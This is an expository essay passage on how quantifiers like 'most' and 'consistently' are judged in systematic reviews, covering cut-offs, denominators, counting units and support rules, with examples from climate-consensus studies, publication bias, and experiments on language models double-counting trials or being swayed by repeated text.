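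Büchter and colleagues write that verbal descriptors "systematically" led to overestimates in the leaflet trials. The gap between words and numbers was statistically significant in all but one of 19 comparisons, which is about as much agreement on direction as research with people produces. But the gap ranged from 3.8 to 45.9 percentage points. For "very common", $I^2$, which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects something other than chance, was 91%. Büchter and colleagues also write that satisfaction was "consistently higher" among people who got numbers. There, $I^2$ was 0%, meaning the 12 comparisons differed by no more than chance would produce. A reader would not guess from the two adverbs that the sizes of the effects varied much more in the first case than in the second.

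### Published cut-offs

Some fields define agreement numerically. Reviewers who cannot pool their trials often grade the evidence as strong, moderate, limited or conflicting, and the grade depends on whether the findings are "consistent". The Cochrane Back Review Group, which covers treatments for neck and back pain, has been an influential source of such methods and first issued guidelines for reviewers in 1997. Later versions include *2009 updated method guidelines for systematic reviews* (Furlan, Pennick and colleagues, 2009) and *2015 updated method guideline for systematic reviews* (Furlan, Malmivaara and colleagues, 2015).

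Reviewers who grade evidence this way commonly set the threshold for "consistent" at 75%. *Minimally invasive and computer-navigated total hip arthroplasty*, a review of hip replacement techniques, counts findings as consistent if at least 75% of the trials point in the same direction. *Effectiveness comparison of inpatient vs. outpatient pulmonary rehabilitation* credits its grading partly to van Tulder, a co-author of both versions of the back pain guidelines. It requires findings "generally consistent in all studies" but specifies in brackets that 75% of the studies is enough.

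Small differences in the wording of a threshold can change the result. In *Swimming induced pulmonary oedema in athletes*, strong, moderate and limited evidence all require more than 75% of studies to agree, and conflicting evidence means less than 75%, so no label applies if exactly three of four studies agree. *Augmented feedback as a therapeutic approach for gait rehabilitation* sets the threshold at 75% for strong evidence and at 67% of the high-quality studies for moderate evidence. Two out of three studies is 66.7%, which falls short of 67% if the threshold is read literally, though the reviewers presumably meant two thirds.

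Research on exercise uses a lower threshold. *A review of correlates of physical activity of children and adolescents* (2000), by Sallis and colleagues, covers 108 studies and lists the variables that were "consistently associated" with how active young people are, such as being male or spending time outdoors. The abstract gives no cut-off for "consistently", but later reviewers who adopted the method do. In *Correlates of Gross Motor Competence in Children and Adolescents*, a variable is classed as having an association if at least 60% of the findings support it. The evidence is "indeterminate/inconsistent" if 34% to 59% support it, and there is no association if 33% or fewer do.

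Other reviewers have used different words for these percentages. *Cross-continental comparison of the association between the physical environment and active transportation* treats 34% to 59% as evidence for a "possible association" and 60% as "convincing evidence". *Physical activity and HIV in sub-Saharan Africa* introduces the percentages as shares of associations but then lists them as shares of studies, which are the same only if each study tested one association.

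In consensual qualitative research, a team codes interviews and settles disagreements by discussion. Researchers usually call a finding "general" if it applies to all participants or all but one, "typical" if it applies to more than half, and "variant" if it applies to at least two but no more than half. Some add "rare" for two or three participants when the sample is larger than 15. Two out of 16 participants is 12.5%, so a "rare" finding can be as frequent as a side effect that European drug regulators would call "very common".

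The table applies the rules to 12 items, treating each as one trial, one association or one interview, depending on the rule.

| Items in agreement | 60% rule | "75% or more" | "More than 75%" | Consensual qualitative research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 (42%) | Indeterminate | Conflicting | Conflicting | Variant |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | Association | Conflicting | Conflicting | Typical |
| 9 of 12 (75%) | Association | Consistent | No label | Typical |
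| 11 of 12 (92%) | Association | Consistent | Consistent | General |

With eight of 12, one reviewer reports an association and another reports conflicting evidence.

### Whether any cut-off is more than a convention

The reviewers mostly justify their cut-offs by citing earlier reviews. A fixed percentage does not account for the number of studies. If a treatment does nothing, each trial is about as likely to favour it as to favour the comparison. The chance that at least 75% of the trials point in the same direction is then 62.5% with four trials, but about 4% with 20.

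Another weakness of the 60% rule is that a variable could meet it by being average. Sallis and colleagues report that about 60% of the associations in their review were statistically significant. If five studies each test a variable once, and each test has a 60% chance of coming out significant, the variable has roughly a two-in-three chance of passing. The association could still be real, since a variable with no link to exercise would seldom produce three significant results in five unless negative results went unpublished. But "consistently" suggests that the variable stands out from the others, and it may not.

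Even so, I would rather check a claim against an arbitrary line than against none at all, and so would most verifiers.

The AAFP, an American association of family doctors, counts evidence as consistent if "most studies found similar or at least coherent conclusions". Verifiers who disagree about "most" will also disagree about "consistent".

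## The denominator: which studies are counted

Two verifiers can agree that "most" means more than half and still disagree about whether "most trials found a benefit" is true. One may count every trial of the treatment, while the other counts only the trials that measured the outcome, and the sentence doesn't specify which set to use.

Even someone who knew the result of every trial ever run could not check "most trials found a benefit" without knowing which trials the writer meant. Everyday statements have the same gap. *Quantifier Domain Selection and Pseudo-Scope* (von Fintel, 1999) borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which somebody says "Everybody is having a good time". A listener who knew exactly when every person who ever lived was having a good time still could not tell whether the sentence was true without knowing which party the speaker meant.

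Linguists call this narrowing domain restriction. Von Fintel represents it as an unpronounced set $C$, which the context supplies and which cuts down the set that the noun stands for. If $A$ is the set of trials and $B$ the set of things that found a benefit, "most trials found a benefit" is true when

$$|A \cap C \cap B| > |(A \cap C) \setminus B|$$

This is the textbook condition for "most" with $C$ added, and $A \cap C$ is the denominator.

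Theorists disagree about where $C$ comes from. In *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000), Stanley and Szabó defend the view that nouns always carry an index for the domain, which makes the restriction part of what the sentence means. On a rival view, the sentence is literally about every trial in the world, and a charitable reader works out that the writer meant something narrower. Von Fintel argues that charity can't explain all the cases. Suppose someone discussing one university class says "At least three women speak two Romance languages". This is plainly true of the world's women, so a charitable listener has no reason to narrow it. Yet a listener who knows that the women in the class are monolingual will answer "That's false".

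When a claim doesn't specify which studies it counts, a verifier can't settle on whatever set makes it true. As von Fintel points out, "everyone is having a good time" would be trivial if it meant only that some group or other is having a good time. Likewise, if even one trial has found a benefit, "most trials found a benefit" is true of the set containing only that trial, so a verifier who looks for a set that fits the claim will nearly always find one.

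The reader of a summary hasn't seen the writer's search results or the rejected papers, whereas a speaker and listener at a party can both see the guests. The set being counted can also change within a few words. In a passage about Sweden that von Fintel takes from Dag Westerståhl, "every tennis player" means every Swedish one, but soon afterwards "most people" dislike foreign tennis players. Similarly, a reviewer who writes "most trials favoured the drug and few reported liver damage" may be taking the first proportion out of 15 trials and the second out of the six that monitored the liver.

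Formal reviews are supposed to let readers trace the set of studies, but many don't. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), another chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, cites a survey of 300 systematic reviews from 2020. At least a fifth of the reviews didn't state which years their search covered, and fewer than half gave any information about a protocol or registration.

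### From search results to the best trials

A reviewer starts with the records her database searches return. She removes duplicates, discards obviously irrelevant records, reads the rest and keeps the studies that meet her criteria. Cumpston and colleagues ask reviewers to report the numbers at each stage, usually in a flow diagram, and any of these numbers could be the denominator.

The number of records a search retrieves is a sensible denominator for statements about the search, such as "one record in 50 concerned children", but a poor one for statements about findings. Many records have nothing to do with the question, several may come from one trial, and the reviewer can lower any percentage by adding a synonym to her search terms.

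Eligible studies are those that meet a review's criteria for the people, the treatment and the comparison. Their total is a suitable denominator for showing how much of the relevant research supports a claim. However, a well-conducted review often includes trials with no usable data on a given outcome. In *Defining the criteria for including studies*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) tell reviewers to include studies whether or not they report outcome data, although reviewers may leave out studies that never measured the outcomes of interest. Dividing by all the eligible studies therefore treats a trial with no data on pain as though it had failed to find a reduction in pain.

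Dividing by the studies that report the outcome avoids this, and it is probably what most readers assume. But it can miss studies whose investigators measured the outcome and left it out because they disliked the result. Cumpston and colleagues argue against excluding a trial just because it doesn't report an outcome, since the investigators may still have assessed it.

Some studies report an outcome without saying which way it went, for example by stating only that satisfaction "did not differ significantly". A reviewer counting how many studies favored the treatment has to guess the direction or drop the study. Dropping such studies tends to make the treatment look better than it is, because investigators are more likely to leave out the direction when the difference was small or unwelcome.

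The narrowest of the usual denominators includes only studies at low risk of bias. It suits a reader who wants to know what the most trustworthy studies found, but it often contains very few studies.

### The midwife-care trials under each denominator

In Scenario 4 of the invented midwife-care review, 12 of the 15 trials have a known direction, and 10 of those favour midwife-led care. The chapter doesn't give the number of records retrieved. All 15 trials report satisfaction, so the eligible trials and the trials reporting the outcome are the same set.

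| Trials in the denominator | Directions known in Scenario 4 | Fuller data |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| The 12 with a reported direction | 10 of 12 (83%) | |
| All five at low risk of bias | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| The four at low risk with a reported direction | 3 of 4 (75%) | |

McKenzie and Brennan report that 83% of the 12 trials favoured midwife-led care, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%. Because they state the 12, a reader who knows that the review had 15 trials can see that three are missing. If they had written only "83% of trials", that reader would have assumed that 12 or 13 trials favoured midwife-led care.

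The three missing trials are Crowe 2010, Parr 2002 and Rowley 1995. In the fuller data, Crowe (odds ratio 1.3) favoured midwife-led care, Rowley (1.02) favoured it only slightly, and Parr (0.85) favoured the other models. Counting the trials by these results gives a share of 80%. Leaving all three out made the share slightly too high, at 83%, and counting them all as unfavourable made it much too low, at 67%.

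A reviewer without the fuller data can still say how far the missing trials could move the result. If $u$ of $n$ trials are known to be favourable and $m$ have an unknown direction, the true share lies in the range

$$\frac{u}{n} \leq p \leq \frac{u+m}{n}$$

which here runs from 10/15 to 13/15, or 67% to 87%. "Most trials favoured midwife-led care" is therefore safe with a threshold of one half, whatever the three trials found. "Trials consistently favoured midwife-led care" is not safe if "consistently" requires 75%, because the range extends to both sides of that line.

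Giving the number of trials doesn't always show which trials were counted, either. In another of the chapter's scenarios, the reviewers excluded three trials that asked about the birth partner's satisfaction, which also leaves 12, but only nine trials are in both groups of 12. In this second group, nine of the 12 odds ratios (75%) favour midwife-led care. Two writers could therefore each report a share "of 12 trials" from the same review and give different figures.

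### How 97% and 33% can describe the same climate papers

In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, John Cook and colleagues (2013) examined 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 that matched the topics "global warming" or "global climate change". Raters classified each abstract by whether it endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Of all the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed this view, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain about the cause and 66.4% took no position. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it.

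The full classification, with the counts behind these percentages, is as follows.

| Rating of the abstract | Number |
|---|---|
| Endorses explicitly, and attributes at least half of the warming to humans | 64 |
| Endorses explicitly, without a figure | 922 |
| Endorses implicitly | 2,910 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |
| Uncertain about the cause | 40 |
| Rejects or minimises implicitly | 54 |
| Rejects or minimises explicitly, without a figure | 15 |
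| Rejects or minimises explicitly, with a figure | 9 |

The endorsements total 3,896, which is 32.6% of all 11,944 abstracts and 97.1% of the 4,014 counted as "taking a position". Those 4,014 include 40 abstracts that describe the cause as uncertain. Without those 40, the share would be 98.0%.

Both main figures are correct, but they measure different things. "About a third of abstracts on global warming endorse human causation" describes what someone would find by reading abstracts at random. "97% of abstracts that take a position endorse human causation" describes how the literature divides when it addresses the question. The second figure can mislead when a writer omits its denominator. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, disputes the claim that "97% of the scientific literature" endorses human-caused climate change, which on a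 plain reading refers to all the papers. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, write of 97% of "relevant climate papers". The word "relevant" qualifies the claim, but readers have to know that it excludes two thirds of the sample.

Some critics cited much lower figures. A post on Econlib, an economics website, passed on a reader's observation that only 64 of the 11,944 abstracts (0.5%) explicitly named humans as the main cause. Ikon London Magazine reproduced a comment whose writer put endorsement at 0.3% and objected to excluding abstracts that took no position.

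These tiny percentages come from applying a very strict rule for support to the widest possible denominator. An abstract about crop yields that never mentions the cause of warming counts against the consensus, as does one that attributes warming to humans without giving a figure. By the same method, only 0.08% of abstracts reject the consensus with a figure. If the denominator is only the 73 abstracts that endorse or reject the consensus with a figure, the 64 endorsements make up 88%. Counting all explicit ratings, with or without a figure, gives 986 endorsements and 24 rejections, or 98% endorsement (94% if the 40 uncertain abstracts are included).

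The critics have a point about wording, because the 97% does not show that 97% of papers say humans caused most of the warming. Three quarters of the endorsements were implicit, and very few abstracts put a figure on the human share. Skeptical Science, a website several of whose members co-wrote the study, says the study deliberately did not limit itself to definitions that quantify the human contribution, because people underestimate scientists' agreement even on the simpler question of whether humans are causing warming.

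Richard Tol argued that the sample was unrepresentative and contained many irrelevant papers, and that the data were of low quality. He recalculated the consensus as 91%. Cook and colleagues traced the 91% to Tol's assumption that rating errors moved abstracts between categories in much the same way throughout the scale, which turned about 300 abstracts with no position into rejections. When the original raters disagreed about an abstract with no position, only 1.8% of the disagreements ended in a rejection. When Cook and colleagues used the observed pattern of errors, the consensus stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1%.

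That answers the arithmetic better than the complaint about the sample, and the reply largely dismisses Tol's other charges of bias as lacking quantitative evidence. Still, irrelevant papers would mostly lower the 33%, since a paper that doesn't address the cause of warming is normally rated "no position". They could inflate the 97% only if raters mistook them for implicit endorsements, and the share of endorsements among abstracts that state a position explicitly gives little sign of that. Tol wrote that he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

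### Silence and unpublished trials

The climate dispute is about whether to count the 7,930 abstracts that had no stated position. Cook's team expected many of them, because scientists tend to write about questions that are still open. An astronomer, for example, doesn't use her abstract to say that the Earth orbits the Sun. If the denominator included all abstracts, agreement would therefore appear to fall as a question became settled.

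The team could test this explanation because they had also asked scientists to rate their own papers, based on the whole paper and not just the abstract. Among papers whose abstracts took no position, 55% of the self-ratings were endorsements. If the scientists who replied were typical, Cook and colleagues estimate, about 7,600 of the papers took a position, nearly twice as many as the abstracts suggested, and 96.7% of those endorsed human causation. The scientists who replied may not have been typical, since those who agree with a consensus may be more willing to answer a survey about it. But the share hardly changed with the larger denominator, which is good evidence that few of the papers whose abstracts took no position rejected human causation.

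Investigators in clinical trials often leave out an outcome for a less innocent reason, which is that the treatment did nothing for it. The trials that do report the outcome then give too favourable a picture. But an unreported outcome isn't always a negative one, so counting these trials as negative is also wrong. A reviewer has to find out why the outcome is missing, perhaps by comparing each article with the trial's registration or by writing to the investigators.

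Whole trials can go missing too, as some of the antidepressant trials in the FDA's files did from the journals. If a share $p$ of all trials is positive and a positive trial is $r$ times as likely to be published as another, the share among published trials is

$$p_{\text{published}} = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

For the antidepressant trials, $p$ is 50.5% and $r$ is about 2, since journals published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the others. The formula gives 67.5%, or 52 of the 77 published trials. The share presented as positive in the journals was higher, at 81%, because articles had recast ten of the other trials as positive.

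This also shows a limit of the range calculated for the midwife trials, which allows for missing results but not for misreported ones. Suppose a reviewer knew that 28 antidepressant trials were unpublished but did not know their results. If she accepted the published results as reported, she would count at least 62 and at most 90 positive trials out of 105, a range of 59% to 86%. The agency counted 50.5% as positive, which is below that range.

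Cumpston and colleagues ask reviewers to list eligible studies that are still in progress, and finished ones that they have not yet included in their review. These lists omit trials that nobody registered or mentioned, but readers can use them to see how many results might soon be added to the denominator.

### When the denominator is whatever the search returned

A research agent can count only the papers it found and opened. If it reads 16 papers and nine of them found a benefit, "most studies found a benefit" is true of those 16, but the reader will probably assume it describes all the studies on the subject.

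The two can differ for the same reason that journals differ from the FDA's files. Suppose 100 trials of a treatment exist and 30 found a benefit. The agent searches for "treatment X reduces pain", and the search engine ranks papers partly by how closely their wording matches the query. It returns 30% of the trials that found a reduction and 10% of the others, so the agent sees nine favourable trials and seven unfavourable ones. The agent reads and counts them correctly, but finds a benefit in 56% of the trials it sees, compared with 30% of all the trials. The formula for published trials gives the same 56% when $r$ is 3.

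These numbers are invented, and a real search might favour negative results or have no slant. Reading more papers may not help. If the slant in the ranking stays the same, 160 papers will give about the same wrong share as 16. Rewording the query or searching a trials register would be more useful.

Human reviewers also depend on what they find, but the Handbook expects them to record how they searched. Cumpston and colleagues want the exact search strategy for each database, including any limits on language or date, and the date of the last search. Reviewers who use AI should also name the tool and its version, and say when and why they used it. An agent could provide much of this information automatically. Without it, someone who asks the same question a month later and gets a different majority can't tell whether the research has changed or only the search results.

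### Restricting the count to better trials

The case for counting only trials at low risk of bias is that a badly run trial shouldn't cancel out a good one. If the same flaw, such as letting patients know which treatment they are getting, biases several trials in the same direction, adding more of them enlarges the majority without making it more believable. In the invented midwife data, for example, all four trials at high risk of bias favour midwife-led care, with odds ratios between 1.5 and 2.3, while the five at low risk range from 0.90 to 1.23.

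When the fuller data are available, restricting the count to trials at low risk of bias doesn't change the proportion that favour midwife-led care, which is 80% both in those trials (four of five) and in all the trials (12 of 15). Counting only the direction of effects treats odds ratios of 1.02 and 2.3 alike, so it can miss a bias that enlarges effects without reversing them. To check whether the weaker trials exaggerate the effect, a reader has to compare effect sizes, as McKenzie and Brennan do. They note that the odds ratios may be smaller in the trials at low risk of bias.

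The main argument against the restriction is that it can leave too few studies to count. In Scenario 4, only four trials at low risk of bias have a known direction, and McKenzie and Brennan consider this too few for a reasonable interpretation. The method that gives an interval of 55% to 95% for ten of 12 gives 30% to 95% for three of four. "Most of the best trials favoured midwife-led care" would describe the four trials accurately but would be almost useless for predicting the result of the next one.

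With so few trials, readers also tend to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence against the treatment. When McKenzie and Brennan combine P values from 13 of the trials, they find strong evidence of a benefit in at least one. When they combine the three low-risk trials that have usable P values, the result is P = 0.314. Their sample write-up says this "suggested there was no effect" in any of the trials, which is too strong because three trials may be too few to detect a modest effect. McKenzie and Brennan warn about this limitation of the method in the same chapter.

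Ratings of bias are judgements as well, and a single rating can change a small denominator. One of the chapter's tables lists Zhang 2011 under "some concerns" instead of "low". Moving it there changes the proportion of favourable trials from three out of four (75%) to two out of three (67%). A reviewer could give weaker trials less weight instead of excluding them, but would then have to justify the weights.

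This discretion is much more dangerous once the reviewer knows the results. Suppose a treatment does nothing, so that each trial is equally likely to fall on either side, and a quality criterion leaves five trials. The chance that at least four of them favour the treatment is 19%. If the reviewer can choose among three plausible criteria after seeing the results, and each leaves five entirely different trials, the chance that at least one criterion gives such a majority is 46%. In practice the sets would overlap and the chance would be lower, but still above 19%. The reviewer needn't be dishonest, since a criterion that removes the unfavourable trials can easily seem the most sensible one.

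McKenzie and Brennan therefore advise reviewers to decide in the protocol, where possible, how they will give priority to trials at low risk of bias. McKenzie and colleagues give a similar rule for eligibility criteria in general. Reviewers may change the criteria when something unforeseen comes up, but not because of what the studies found, and they must document and justify the change. They also suggest checking how much a late decision affects the result. For the midwife trials, a reviewer who thought late of counting only trials at low risk of bias could report "three of the four trials at low risk of bias" beside "ten of the 12 with a reported direction", and add that three more trials gave no direction.

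## The unit: studies, publications or results

Two reviewers can agree on which research to include and still report different majorities, because one counts papers and the other counts trials. Suppose seven papers cover a treatment. Four report on trial A and one on trial B, and all five favour the treatment. The sixth reports on trial C and the seventh on trials D and E, and none of these three trials favours it. So 71% of the papers (five of seven) favour the treatment, but only 40% of the trials (two of five) do.

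### Several papers from one trial

A large trial collects more data than one article can hold, so the investigators usually publish the main result first, then papers on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer follow-up. They may also present parts of the trial at conferences. Papers from WOSCOPS, a trial of the cholesterol drug pravastatin that Krishna and colleagues use as a test case, were still appearing in 2017, 22 years after its main report.

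Later papers from a trial are often worth reading, but they describe the same patients. If the healthier patients happened to be in the treatment group, that imbalance affects the results in every paper from the trial, whereas a second trial would have assigned its own patients afresh.

Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, chapter 5 of the Cochrane Handbook, treat the study as the unit of interest. In Cochrane reviews of treatments, reviewers must link all the reports of a study. They should keep the secondary reports, which may contain useful details about how the investigators ran the study, but they have to choose which report to take the results from and justify the choice.

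It can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same trial. They may not cite each other, may share no authors, and may give conflicting accounts of the design or results. A registration number is the clearest link, but many older trials don't have one. Li and colleagues suggest also comparing authors, sponsors, grant numbers, hospitals, doses, dates and numbers of participants, and writing to the investigators if doubts remain.

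The invented midwife-care data contain a puzzle of this kind. Another table in the chapter gives the results of three of the 15 trials (Finn 1997, Kidman 2007 and Waldenstrom 2001) to different trials. Finn's and Kidman's means and standard deviations match those of Crowe 2010 for care before and after the birth, and Waldenstrom's odds ratio and P value match those of Zhang 2011 for care before the birth. McKenzie and Brennan presumably reused the numbers to avoid inventing more, but a reviewer who saw this in real papers would suspect that she had 12 trials, not 15. All three apparent duplicates favour midwife-led care, so removing them would cut the favourable share from 12 of 15 (80%) to nine of 12 (75%). She would also have to find out why Finn has 351 participants and Crowe 368.

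A single paper can also cover more than one cohort (a group of people followed over time). *Maternal SARS-CoV-2 infection during pregnancy and child neurodevelopmental outcomes*, a review of observational studies, counts 12 cohorts in 11 papers because one paper analysed two cohorts separately.

### Several results from one paper

Investigators often measure several outcomes in one study, using more than one questionnaire and on more than one occasion. One midwife-care trial contributed 11 of the 32 satisfaction outcomes, so it would make up 34% of a count of outcomes but only 7% of a count of trials.

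Those 11 outcomes are worth far less than 11 separate trials, because they come from the same participants. A woman who liked her midwife will tend to give good ratings throughout. López-López, in *Dealing with effect size multiplicity*, warns that several effect sizes from the same people can make the data in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of effect sizes) depend on one another. If $m$ results are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

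$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. For 11 results with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8.

McKenzie and Brennan therefore let each study contribute only one outcome to a synthesis, and this includes a simple count of directions. (In a trial with several treatment groups, the unit can be one comparison between groups.)

Some reviewers combine the outcomes within each study instead of choosing one. *The Impact of Modifying Food Service Practices in Secondary Schools*, a review of school meals, gives a study a direction if at least 70% of its outcomes in the same category agree, and otherwise records "no change or mixed effects". This uses more of the data, but overlapping outcomes can then outweigh the rest. Some studies measured both whole foods and the nutrients in them, so the reviewers also ran the analysis without the overlapping measures. McKenzie and Brennan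 are wary of merging directions by formula. They don't yet recommend one version, which also takes statistical significance into account, because they doubt its underlying rule is valid.

### Diet in pregnancy, counted three ways

At the 2024 Global Evidence Summit, researchers presented a re-analysis of a review of diet in pregnancy and children's neurocognitive development. The review covered 40 articles with 436 results. The researchers classified each result as favouring higher exposure to the food or nutrient, lower exposure, or neither. They then compared counting every result with giving each article one vote. The counts for cognitive development were as follows:

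| What they counted | Favours higher exposure | Favours lower exposure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 separate results | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| 21 articles, if more than 50% of an article's results agree | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| 21 articles, if more than 70% of an article's results agree | 43% | 14% | 43% |

The rise from 51% to 57% has two causes. Giving every article one vote reduces the influence of articles with many results. It also ignores how divided each article's results were, so 60% agreement counts as much as 100%. A smaller, invented set of four articles shows the two effects separately.

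| Article | Results favouring higher exposure | Vote under the 50% rule | Vote under the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) | Not higher | Not higher |
| 2 | 3 of 5 (60%) | Higher | Neither |
| 3 | 3 of 4 (75%) | Higher | Higher |
| 4 | 1 of 1 (100%) | Higher | Higher |

Counting results gives 13 of 30, or 43%, because the first article supplies two thirds of them. Averaging the four articles' percentages, which weights each article equally, gives 66%. Turning each percentage into a vote raises the figure to 75%. The percentages from the re-analysis don't show how much of its six-point rise came from each change.

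Articles with mixed results more simply explain the fall from 57% to 43%. An article in which two of three results favour higher exposure passes the 50% rule but fails the 70% one. An article with a single result in one direction passes both, so raising the threshold can exclude only articles that report more than one result.

The percentages correspond to roughly 12 articles favouring higher exposure, five favouring lower and four favouring neither under the 50% rule, and nine, three and nine under the 70% rule. Five articles therefore moved to "neither", and none moved between higher and lower. If "most" means more than half of all 21 articles, "Most articles favoured higher exposure" is true under the first rule and false under the second. Among the articles that still had a direction, however, the share favouring higher exposure rose slightly, from 12 of 17 (71%) to nine of 12 (75%).

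Several articles can use the same cohort of mothers and children, so counting one vote per article can also give a single study more than one vote. *The landscape of pregnancy and prepregnancy cohorts* found 37 cohorts with data on mothers' nutrition and 44 studies of its effects, so some cohorts have probably produced more than one study.

### Recognising a shared trial and still counting it twice

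GPT-5.5 made its mistake with the erenumab papers in an experiment by Krishna and colleagues, who tested five models on 14 clinical "families". Each family consists of one medical claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions, whose origins the researchers had checked against trial records. Three of the ten original families test only whether a model can tell a second report of the same trial from a report of a different trial. Most of the others test whether it can handle evidence that is about the wrong patients or against the claim.

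The researchers gave each model two tasks in separate calls, so that its answer to one could not influence the other. In the recognition task, the model saw the initial evidence and two additions, and had to choose the one that added independent evidence. It did this five times with the additions in each order. In the aggregation task, the model assessed the claim using the initial evidence and one addition, and its answer included a yes-or-no flag for "independent corroboration".

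GPT-5.5 chose the separate trial in all 10 recognition calls for each of the three families. But in all 5 aggregation calls per family, it flagged the second report of the same trial as independent corroboration. It did not make this mistake in the 45 control calls, which added either an exact copy or nothing.

A difference in instructions may explain much of the gap. The recognition instructions define independent evidence and exclude another publication from the same study, while the aggregation instructions contain no such definition. When the researchers added a general rule about same-trial reports to the aggregation task for one family, GPT-5.5 no longer made the error in any of the five calls and still credited the separate trial. So it could apply the distinction when told to, but a research agent without such an instruction may still count papers as trials.

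Krishna and colleagues then tested an instruction to group the evidence by study before judging it, using two later families, one on early HIV treatment and one on lung cancer. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5 in each family, and the model still credited the separate trial in all 5. However, the input included trial identifiers, which a research agent would normally have to find itself.

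The other four models had mixed results. The last two columns of the table give the number of aggregation calls with the error before and after the grouping instruction.

| Model | Original families with 10 of 10 correct in recognition | HIV family | Lung cancer family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
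| Gemma3-4B | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | no valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |

Gemma and Llama were right in five of ten recognition calls per original family, the score a model would get by always choosing the same position. Because of format problems, the four smaller models each produced only 395 to 480 valid answers from 550 planned calls, and the researchers did not score the rest.

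GPT-5.5 made errors in all 15 calls, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the calls cover only three families. Krishna and colleagues treat the family as the unit because repeating a call only shows how stable the answer is. They also selected the families to test particular contrasts, so the results can't show how often models double-count trials in ordinary medical questions.

### When repeated text outweighs distinct sources

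A second paper from a trial usually adds something new, such as longer follow-up, but repetition can sway models even when it adds nothing. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with web documents on both sides. In one experiment, four models received paragraphs that contradicted their initial answers. The models changed 63% to 68% of their answers when the paragraphs came from different documents, and 70% to 77% when the paragraphs were all rewordings of one document.

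When an answer changed, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7 to 2.2). The comparison may also overstate the effect of repetition, because the questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, whereas a model can produce as many rewordings as an experiment needs. In one caption, Naphade makes a weaker claim than the headline result, describing rewordings as "often matching or approaching" the power of distinct evidence.

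The advantage of repetition shrank when the models started with one document on each side. Different documents then had more effect than rewordings on Llama-3.1-70B, but rewordings still sometimes had more effect on smaller models.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) distinguished repetition from real agreement. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, each in a table with a named source, and had the models choose one. With one table on each side, the models generally chose the fact from a government source over the one from a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

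| What the model saw against one government table | Average shift in preference | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| One table that named two users as its sources | 6 points | Government |

Showing one user's table twice was almost as persuasive as having two users agree. When a single table carried both users' names, their agreement made little difference. Most of the shift therefore came from seeing the text twice.

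Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility cut the effect by up to 79.2%. The facts were artificial and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so a research agent may behave differently. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their simple setting, but say it is harder with real documents and can discard information about who agrees with whom.

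### Counting each study once

Whether to merge publications from the same study depends on the claim. The 97% figure for climate research describes the positions taken in abstracts, so the abstract is a reasonable unit for it. For a claim about what trials found, a reviewer or a research agent can build a table with one row per trial before choosing a quantifier.

1. Give every study an identifier, using its registration number if it has one. Otherwise, make up a label and record the sponsor, sites, dates and number of participants. A paper that reports two trials gets two identifiers.
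2. Merge all the reports with the same identifier into one row, and keep the list of papers in that row. If it remains unclear whether two reports belong together, count them both ways and report any difference in the majority.
3. Select one result from each study by a rule fixed before anyone looks at the results. The rule should specify which outcome, measuring instrument and time point come first, and which report to use if the reports disagree.
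4. Count the rows.

The third step matters because a trial with several outcomes has several chances of a favourable result. If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures four unrelated outcomes, there is a 94% chance that at least one favours the treatment. The chance is lower if the outcomes are related, but still more than half unless they all move together.

For the seven papers on trials A to E, a reviewer interested in pain might decide in advance to use pain scores at 12 weeks, taken from the main report where possible. Trial A's four papers then share one row, and the paper on trials D and E takes up two rows. If the selected results point the same way as the papers did, she can write that seven papers reported five trials, two of which favoured the treatment.

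## The support rule: what counts as finding an effect

To count the trials that found an effect, a reviewer who has listed one trial per row must first mark each row "yes" or "no". She might write "yes" whenever the estimate favours the treatment, however slightly, or only when the result is statistically significant. She might instead require an effect above some minimum size, or go by what the investigators concluded.

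The invented midwife-care trials have enough data to try three of the four rules. (Nobody wrote the trials up, so they have no conclusions to count.)

| Support rule | Trials that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The odds ratio is above 1 | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| The odds ratio is at least 1.25 | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| The result favours midwife-led care, with a two-sided P value under 0.10 | 7 of 15 | 47% |
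| The result favours midwife-led care, with a two-sided P value under 0.05 | 4 of 15 | 27% |

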